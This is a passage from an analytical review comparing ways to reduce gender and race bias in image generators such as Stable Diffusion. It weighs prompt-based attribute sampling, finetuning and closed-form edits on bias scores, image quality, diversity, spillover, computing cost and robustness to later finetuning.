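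|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.043, 50.1 | 0.057, 50.7 | 0.050, 48.7 |
| Race | 0.182, 52.0 | 0.159, 54.2 | 0.147, 52.7 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.187, 50.5 | 0.183, 45.4 | 0.184, 45.2 |

Only the difference for eyeglasses is large, at about five points. The others are between half a point and about two points, and each figure comes from a single run of 10,000 images. The experiment shows how to set up a comparison of image damage from prompting and finetuning, but it can't show which does less, because the generator takes no text and neither method tested changes its weights.

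The paper's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are not matched, but two pairs of methods happen to be about equally far from the target. On gender, Shen and colleagues' finetuned model was 0.050 from the target and had an FID of 161, while DiffLens was 0.046 from it and had an FID of 113. DiffLens uses labelled images to find the features inside the network that carry an attribute, then edits those features during generation. On race, the finetuned model was 0.198 from the target and *Debias Anything* was 0.195 from it, with FIDs of 161 and 115 respectively.

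These pairs suggest that finetuning reduced image quality more than the other methods did for the same balance, but they exaggerate the difference. The finetuned model has the same FID for every attribute, so it was probably one model trained for both gender and race, whereas the other methods balanced one attribute at a time. The prompts also used a different template from its training prompts, and FID against face photographs is a rough measure of quality.

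*LightFair* reports quality scores for a larger group of five methods with similar gender bias. Their bias scores fall between 0.38 and 0.41, too close to distinguish given their spreads. Of the two methods that change the weights, MIST nearly kept the original aesthetic score, at 4.69, while Shen and colleagues' finetuning fell to 4.38. The three that leave the weights alone range from 4.71 for Balancing Act to 4.36 for ITI-GEN, which also had the lowest match with the prompt and the least similarity to the original pictures. ITI-GEN's result fits FairQueue's finding that trained vectors can disturb the early layout. When methods have similar gender bias, then, whether they change the weights is a poor predictor of image quality.

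### Variety within each group

Even when a method balances women and men, the people within each group can become more alike. In an illustration from *Debias Anything*, six random starting points without guidance gave six women, one looking away and another turning her head. Guidance toward an even split turned three of the six into men and made the faces sharper, but all six now faced the camera from the centre of the picture. Pushing images toward what an encoder recognises as "a man" or "a woman" tends to favour typical pictures of each.

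The paper's diversity term is meant to make images less typical. At intervals during denoising, the program takes the model's current estimate of the finished picture, adds noise to it and denoises it again. A typical picture returns almost unchanged, while an unusual one becomes more typical. The program measures how far the predicted encoder vector has moved and steers images toward larger movements. With the term switched on, one of the women in the illustration looked older, and one of the men had a moustache and his head at a different angle.

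The Vendi scores are weaker evidence than the pictures. On the smaller face generator, the diversity term raised the score from 6.26 to 6.43 for gender and from 6.62 to 6.91 for eyeglasses. A score near 6 for 5,000 faces is low because any two portraits are similar in many ways, not because the model drew only six people. The paper gives no score for the unguided model in the same test. A separate run of 1,000 unguided images scored 5.94, lower than any of the guided scores. The runs differ in size, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they don't confirm that guidance had reduced variety.

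Pooling women and men in one Vendi score can also hide a loss of diversity among women. Suppose a model draws 192 men and 8 women, each group divided evenly among four completely different looks. The Vendi score for all 200 images is 4.7. After an intervention, the model draws 100 men in the same four looks and 100 women in only two. The pooled score rises to 5.7 because women now make up half the set, but the score for women alone falls from 4 to 2.

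Scoring images of women and men separately avoids this problem but requires many images from the original model. If 5% of that model's images for an occupation show women, a developer needs to generate about 1,000 to get 50 images of women to compare with 50 made after the intervention. Adding "female" to the prompt would be quicker, but the developer would then be measuring the variety of images from a different prompt.

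Broken images can also raise a diversity score. In one of the paper's tests, a stronger push toward unusual faces raised the Vendi score from 6.47 to 7.31, while FID worsened from 19.2 to 23.8 and the share of images that resembled real photographs fell from 81% to 77%. A diversity score is therefore worth reporting only alongside a quality check on the same images.

*LightFair* reports the Inception Score, which it describes as a measure of both quality and diversity. The score depends on how many object categories a recognition network finds across the images, so it is of little use for portraits. The original model scores 1.26, close to the minimum of 1, and the other methods on version 1.5 score between 1.24 and 1.30 in the gender test. A model that generated the same woman's face every time could get a similar score.

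None of these studies measures variety separately for women and men in Stable Diffusion, so it is unclear whether group words or finetuning reduces it more. Group words can produce a standard look, as de Groote and Riccio's artists found. Finetuning with a classifier could also reduce variety by favouring faces that the classifier recognises easily.

### Spillover to other attributes

An intervention that targets gender can also change the distribution of race or age in the generated images. The clearest comparison of this spillover comes from Shen and colleagues, who balanced only gender or only race and then measured both.

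| Method | Race bias score after balancing gender | Gender bias score after balancing race |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| debiasVL | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Finetuning | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Finetuning for race raised the gender score by 0.07, equivalent to a gender split moving from about 84/16 to 87/13. This increase is uncertain because scores varied widely across the 50 test occupations, with standard deviations of 0.29 before finetuning and 0.27 after. If the two sets of scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.056, so the increase could easily be chance.

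The scores aren't independent, because both models generated images of the same occupations. An occupation that was heavily male before race finetuning probably stayed that way, which would make the average change more precise than the separate spreads suggest. The increase would be statistically significant if the before and after scores had a correlation of about 0.6 or more. Testing this would require the change for each occupation, not just the paper's averages. Even a significant result would describe only one training run, and a second run might shift gender differently.

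For debiasVL, the spillover is too large to dismiss as noise. Removing race from the prompt's vectors raised the gender score by 0.17, about 3.5 times the standard error even if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. Removing gender raised the race score to 0.49, just below its maximum of 0.50, so almost every prompt produced people from a single racial group.

The effect on age is also uncertain. The average share of old people fell from 20.2% to 14.7% after finetuning for gender and race, but these averages differ by only 1.1 standard errors if they are treated as independent. The drop would be statistically significant only if the shares before and after finetuning had a correlation of about 0.7 or more.

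The drop, if real, could come from the change in gender balance alone, without finetuning making anyone look younger. As an invented example, suppose 24% of the men a model draws look old but only 5% of the women do. With 80% men, about 20% of all the people look old. With equal numbers of women and men, the share falls to 14.5%, although neither group has changed. A developer should therefore measure age separately for women and men. If the shares within each gender stay the same, the drop comes from the original model's tendency to draw women younger, and balancing gender by adding "female" to half the prompts could produce the same drop.

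*Debias Anything* found a similar link between eyeglasses and gender in its smaller face generator. At the highest guidance strength, steering toward more glasses shifted the gender split from about 57/43 to about 74/26, probably because glasses and gender were correlated in the training photographs. Measuring only eyeglasses would have shown the improvement there but missed the shift in gender.

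## Choosing, combining and maintaining an intervention

People who use a closed service can change only the wording of the prompt. Those who have the model's weights can use any of the methods, so they have to weigh the cost, the variety of prompts they expect, and who should be able to change the target or undo the intervention.

| | Attribute sampling with group words | Finetuning | Closed-form edit |
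|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who can write a prompt | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Anyone with the weights of a suitable model, such as version 1.4 |
| Work before use | Writing a word list and testing it | A training run and tests | A short calculation, validation images and tests |
| Added time per image | Almost none, unless a language model rewrites the prompt | Almost none | None |
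| Unfamiliar prompts | Keep their full skew if the program misses them | Become partly more balanced | May change little, or shift by accident |
| Changing the target | Edit a list | Train again | Compute a new edit |
| Undoing it | Delete the added word | Switch off the LoRA or reload the old weights | Reload the old matrices |

### Unexpected prompts

Attribute sampling helps only when the program recognises that a prompt needs a group word. Let c be the share of neutral prompts it recognises, r the bias score that remains after it adds a word, and b the original bias score. Then

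average bias score = c × r + (1 − c) × b

On the 40 web captions that Shen and colleagues tested, the original model had a gender score of 0.60 and the finetuned model had a score of 0.32. If group words leave a gap of 0.03, the upper estimate from Seshadri and colleagues' caption test, the program would have to recognise 49% of the prompts for attribute sampling to match finetuning, and 88% to bring the average score down to 0.10.

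The calculation is rough because it assumes that the prompts the detector misses are as skewed as the rest. Even so, a fairly crude detector could reduce average bias more than finetuning. The remaining bias would be distributed differently, since every missed prompt would keep its full skew.

A finetuned model can still produce biased images for some prompts, but a developer can add those prompts to the training set. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* searches automatically for prompts that expose a model's bias. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used such prompts to train the text encoder of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, which already had a debiasing LoRA, for 2,000 more steps. The share of men in its images fell further, and the model became harder to push back toward generating men. The researchers reported results only for prompts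 that favour men, so the extra training might have overcorrected prompts that favour women.

### Computing costs

Shen and colleagues' training run took 384 A100-hours. Once trained, a finetuned model needs almost no extra computation per image, while some kinds of prompting add computation to every request. The table shows how many four-image requests it takes before that extra computation reaches 384 A100-hours.

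| Extra work | Time per request | Requests to reach 384 card-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a large language model | 20 seconds | 69,000 |
| Fair Diffusion's extra noise predictions | 9.6 seconds | 144,000 |
| Rewriting by the small model Phi-4 | 0.4 seconds | 3.5 million |
| Adding a word from a list | Almost 0 | No practical limit |

The rewriting times come from Peinl. The figure for Fair Diffusion comes from *LightFair*, which measured 0.118 seconds per denoising step, compared with 0.070 for Shen and colleagues' model. Over 50 steps and four images, the difference adds up to 9.6 seconds. The comparison treats all graphics cards as equal and assumes that rewriting occupies a whole card, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

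A developer who pays another company for the language model needs prices instead of times:

break-even requests = 384 × price of an A100-hour ÷ price of one rewrite

At assumed prices of $2 per A100-hour and $0.001 per rewrite, the training run would cost $768, as much as 768,000 rewrites. A service with 10,000 requests a day would reach that number in 77 days, and one with 100 a day would take 21 years.

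The training side of this comparison leaves out failed runs, staff time and later changes. An initial run and three retrainings for a new target or base model would take about 1,536 GPU-hours in total. *LightFair* takes less compute to train and needs only a single consumer GPU. It also aimed for unequal shares by weighting the groups differently in the loss. It trained "doctor" toward 70% men and, separately, toward 30% men, but each target still needed its own training.

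At the assumed price, a single finetuning run would be a small expense for a company. Smith and colleagues call the computing cost of deeper interventions, including finetuning, prohibitive, which is true for someone with one home computer. The stronger economic argument for prompting is that a word list costs almost nothing to run, so finetuning never becomes cheaper.

### Finetuning a debiased model again

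People who download open models often finetune them again to add an art style or a particular character. He and colleagues, in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, tested whether a debiasing edit survives this. They used UCE, the closed-form edit, to balance gender in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then finetuned the edited model in four ways:

- Full finetuning changed all the weights, using 1,220 captioned images in the style of the manga series *Naruto*.
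- LoRA used the same images but trained only the text encoder.
- DoRA, a variant of LoRA, also trained only the text encoder on these images.
- DreamBooth, which teaches a model a particular subject, used three to five photographs of each object or pet.

None of this training was about gender or occupations. He and colleagues report that all four methods weakened the debiasing across six professions. The average change in their gender measure was 0.057 for DreamBooth and 0.115 for each of the other three.

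The measure itself is unclear. The paper defines it as the distance from an even split, with 0 as perfect balance, but the edited model's values all lie between 0.50 and 0.63. They look more like the share of one gender, with 0.50 as balance. On that reading, the values convert to these average bias scores:

| Model | Average gender bias score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 |
| After UCE | 0.09 |
| UCE, then full finetuning | 0.26 |
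| UCE, then DoRA | 0.20 |
| UCE, then LoRA | 0.28 |
| UCE, then DreamBooth | 0.19 |

Later finetuning would then have undone between a fifth and two-fifths of the improvement, though it didn't always restore the old skew. For teachers, LoRA moved the share from 0.53 to 0.24, a large imbalance in the opposite direction. Under the paper's own definition, this change would count as an improvement.

The sample is also small, with 30 images per profession. If two models both have a true share of 50% and generate their images independently, their measured shares will differ by about 0.10 on average. The reported change of 0.115 is barely larger than that, and DreamBooth's change is smaller. The study therefore gives good reason to retest a model after customising it, but only weak evidence about how much debiasing the model loses.

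Later training could plausibly weaken a UCE edit even if it leaves the edited matrices intact. UCE calculates its edit from the vectors that the text encoder produces for words such as "CEO". If training changes the text encoder, those words produce different vectors, and the edit no longer fits them. He and colleagues recommend editing the model again after finetuning. They didn't test models debiased by training, such as Shen and colleagues', so the debiasing in those models might last longer or fade faster.

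A prompt program can keep adding "female" or "male" after the model has learned a new style, and it will still work if the new model follows those words. But anyone who downloads the weights and runs them directly bypasses the program and gets the model's original demographic skew in full.

### The dispute over prompting

Smith and colleagues call prompt engineering "a superficial patch rather than a cure". Their best argument is that prompting leaves the model's associations unchanged. Without the added words, the model still generates mostly male engineers, and anyone who builds on its weights inherits the problem. They also object that prompting makes users responsible for fairness.

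Prompting is an option for people who can't retrain the model. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a paper on prompting toward a chosen target, points out that changing the weights requires a training pipeline and may reduce image quality or erase other things the model has learned.

A stronger argument for prompting is that it lets users choose the target. In a prompt program, the target is a list of groups and their shares that people can read, dispute and edit. In Bonna and colleagues' DebiasPI, for example, the user sets the quotas. Finetuning stores the target in the weights, so a user who wants to know it has to generate hundreds of images and count. Smith and colleagues themselves criticize researchers for seldom defending their targets, which is a reason to keep those targets open to change.

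The strength of each argument depends on who runs the program. The burden falls on users only if they have to write the group words themselves, but a service can add those words automatically. Users have less control over a service that rewrites their prompts without showing them than over a published LoRA they can switch off. Prompting is transparent only if the service shows the final prompt and lets users change it.

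"Cure" also overstates what finetuning has achieved, since Shen and colleagues' finetuned model still had about half the original gender bias score on web captions. The "patch" criticism is fair for open weights, because the developer can't make people use the prompt program, but it is much weaker for a hosted service, where every request passes through the program.

### Using two methods together

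*LightFair*'s researchers combined their text encoder with denoising networks that other methods had already debiased.

| Method | Gender score alone | Gender score with *LightFair* |
|---|---|---|
| *LightFair* | 0.30 | – |
| UCE | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Finetuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The paper presents both combinations as evidence that *LightFair* complements other methods. The table doesn't support this for UCE, because *LightFair* did just as well alone. The combination with Shen and colleagues' finetuning looks better than either method alone, but its 0.07 improvement over *LightFair* is smaller than the 0.08 by which *LightFair*'s own score varied between repeats.

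Loading two LoRAs together is another option. The researchers had trained one for gender and one for race, and using both on version 1.5 lowered the combined gender-and-race score from 0.29 to 0.14, or from 87% to 42% of the maximum for six combinations (0.33). In a different test, Shen and colleagues' joint training lowered the score from 84% to 24% of its maximum. Separate LoRAs save a training run, but using both changed the pictures much more than using one. Similarity to the original images was 63 with both, 80 with the gender LoRA alone and 86 with the race LoRA alone.

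The most useful combination may be to add group words to the prompts that a program recognises and use finetuned weights for the rest, but none of these papers tests it. It would work only if the finetuned model still drew a woman when the prompt asked for one. *LightFair* checked four prompts that named a gender, with 20 images each, and found no mismatches. With only 20 images, the true error rate for a prompt could be as high as 14%, so a developer should repeat the check with more images.

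Adding a fairness instruction to a finetuned model's prompt is riskier than naming a demographic group. The instruction and the finetuning both change who the model depicts when the prompt names no group, so together they could overcorrect. Naming the group avoids this because the prompt, rather than the model's default, determines who appears.

### Case 1: a newsroom using a closed service

The pass marks in these three cases are examples that a reader could replace.

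A newsroom can't change the service's weights, so it should start with attribute sampling. Before each request, an editor or a small program assigns the group words and records them in a separate tally for each kind of story.

The newsroom should then check every common subject separately, because an average could hide subjects for which the intervention made bias worse. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) tested debiasing prompts on OpenAI's video generator and found that they reduced bias for occupations associated with men and white people. But they made it worse for some occupations associated with women or Black people, including nurses and postal workers.

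For each subject, editors could generate 50 images with each group word and reject the method if fewer than 42 match the word. A service that follows the word 90% of the time would fail this check only about 6% of the time, while one that follows it 75% of the time would fail about 90% of the time. Editors should also check skin tone separately, because when Bonna and colleagues had DALL-E 3 balance race, gender became more balanced but skin tones became less varied.

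If the service's images don't meet the target, the editors can generate extra images and choose among them to meet it. This is practical when the missing group appears in one image out of ten, because editors will need ten attempts on average to get one. If the group appears in only one out of a hundred, the newsroom should use a photograph or another service.

### Case 2: a company serving Stable Diffusion 3.5

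Attribute sampling is still the best first choice, even though the company has the weights. All requests pass through the company's own program, so users of the service can't bypass the intervention. UCE doesn't suit this architecture, and there is less evidence for finetuning it than for finetuning version 1.5. *LightFair* barely reduced bias in a transformer-based Stable Diffusion model.

A program should choose the demographic groups, and a word list or small language model should add them to the prompt. Peinl generated four images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo in 2.6 seconds on one A6000 Ada card, so a 20-second prompt rewrite would take several times as long as generating the images. The service should also show users the added words and let them remove them.

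The company should reject this method if the program recognises too few of the neutral prompts that real users send. Assume the gender score is 0.77 originally, about what Park and colleagues found for version 3.5, and 0.03 after adding a word. The program would have to recognise about 91% of neutral prompts to bring the average down to 0.10. Staff can estimate the recognition rate by labelling a few hundred prompts from the service's logs.

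A second check is whether the pictures match the added words. Testing 50 occupations with 400 images each would take about 3.6 hours on one graphics card at Peinl's speed, so the company can repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

The fallback depends on which check fails. If the program misses too many prompts of certain kinds, the company can finetune the model on those kinds and keep using group words for the rest. If the images don't match the group word for some occupations, the company can redraw the mismatched ones. It could also finetune the model on images whose captions include the group word, which trains it to follow that word.

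### Case 3: a developer releasing open weights

A developer who releases the model's weights should start with finetuning, because the weights are the only part that every user will have. For a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best evidence supports finetuning the text encoder toward a target distribution. The developer should merge the change into the default weights so that users get it without installing anything. Publishing the original weights and the target distribution too would let users see what target was chosen and undo the change.

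Users will customise the model, which could undo the reduction in bias, so passing the usual bias and quality tests isn't enough. Before release, the developer should finetune copies in a few common ways, such as on an art style and on a single subject, and repeat the bias test with several hundred images per occupation. The developer should also customise the original model in the same ways for comparison, and could reject the release if any copy loses more than half of the improvement.

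If the debiasing doesn't survive users' own finetuning, the developer can publish it as a separate LoRA for them to add afterwards. The LoRA may work less well on customised weights than on those it was trained with, so the release should include the test prompts and a program that calculates the bias score. If UCE suits the model, users could instead rerun the edit. In either case, the developer can include attribute sampling in the example code, but has to assume that many people will run the weights without it.
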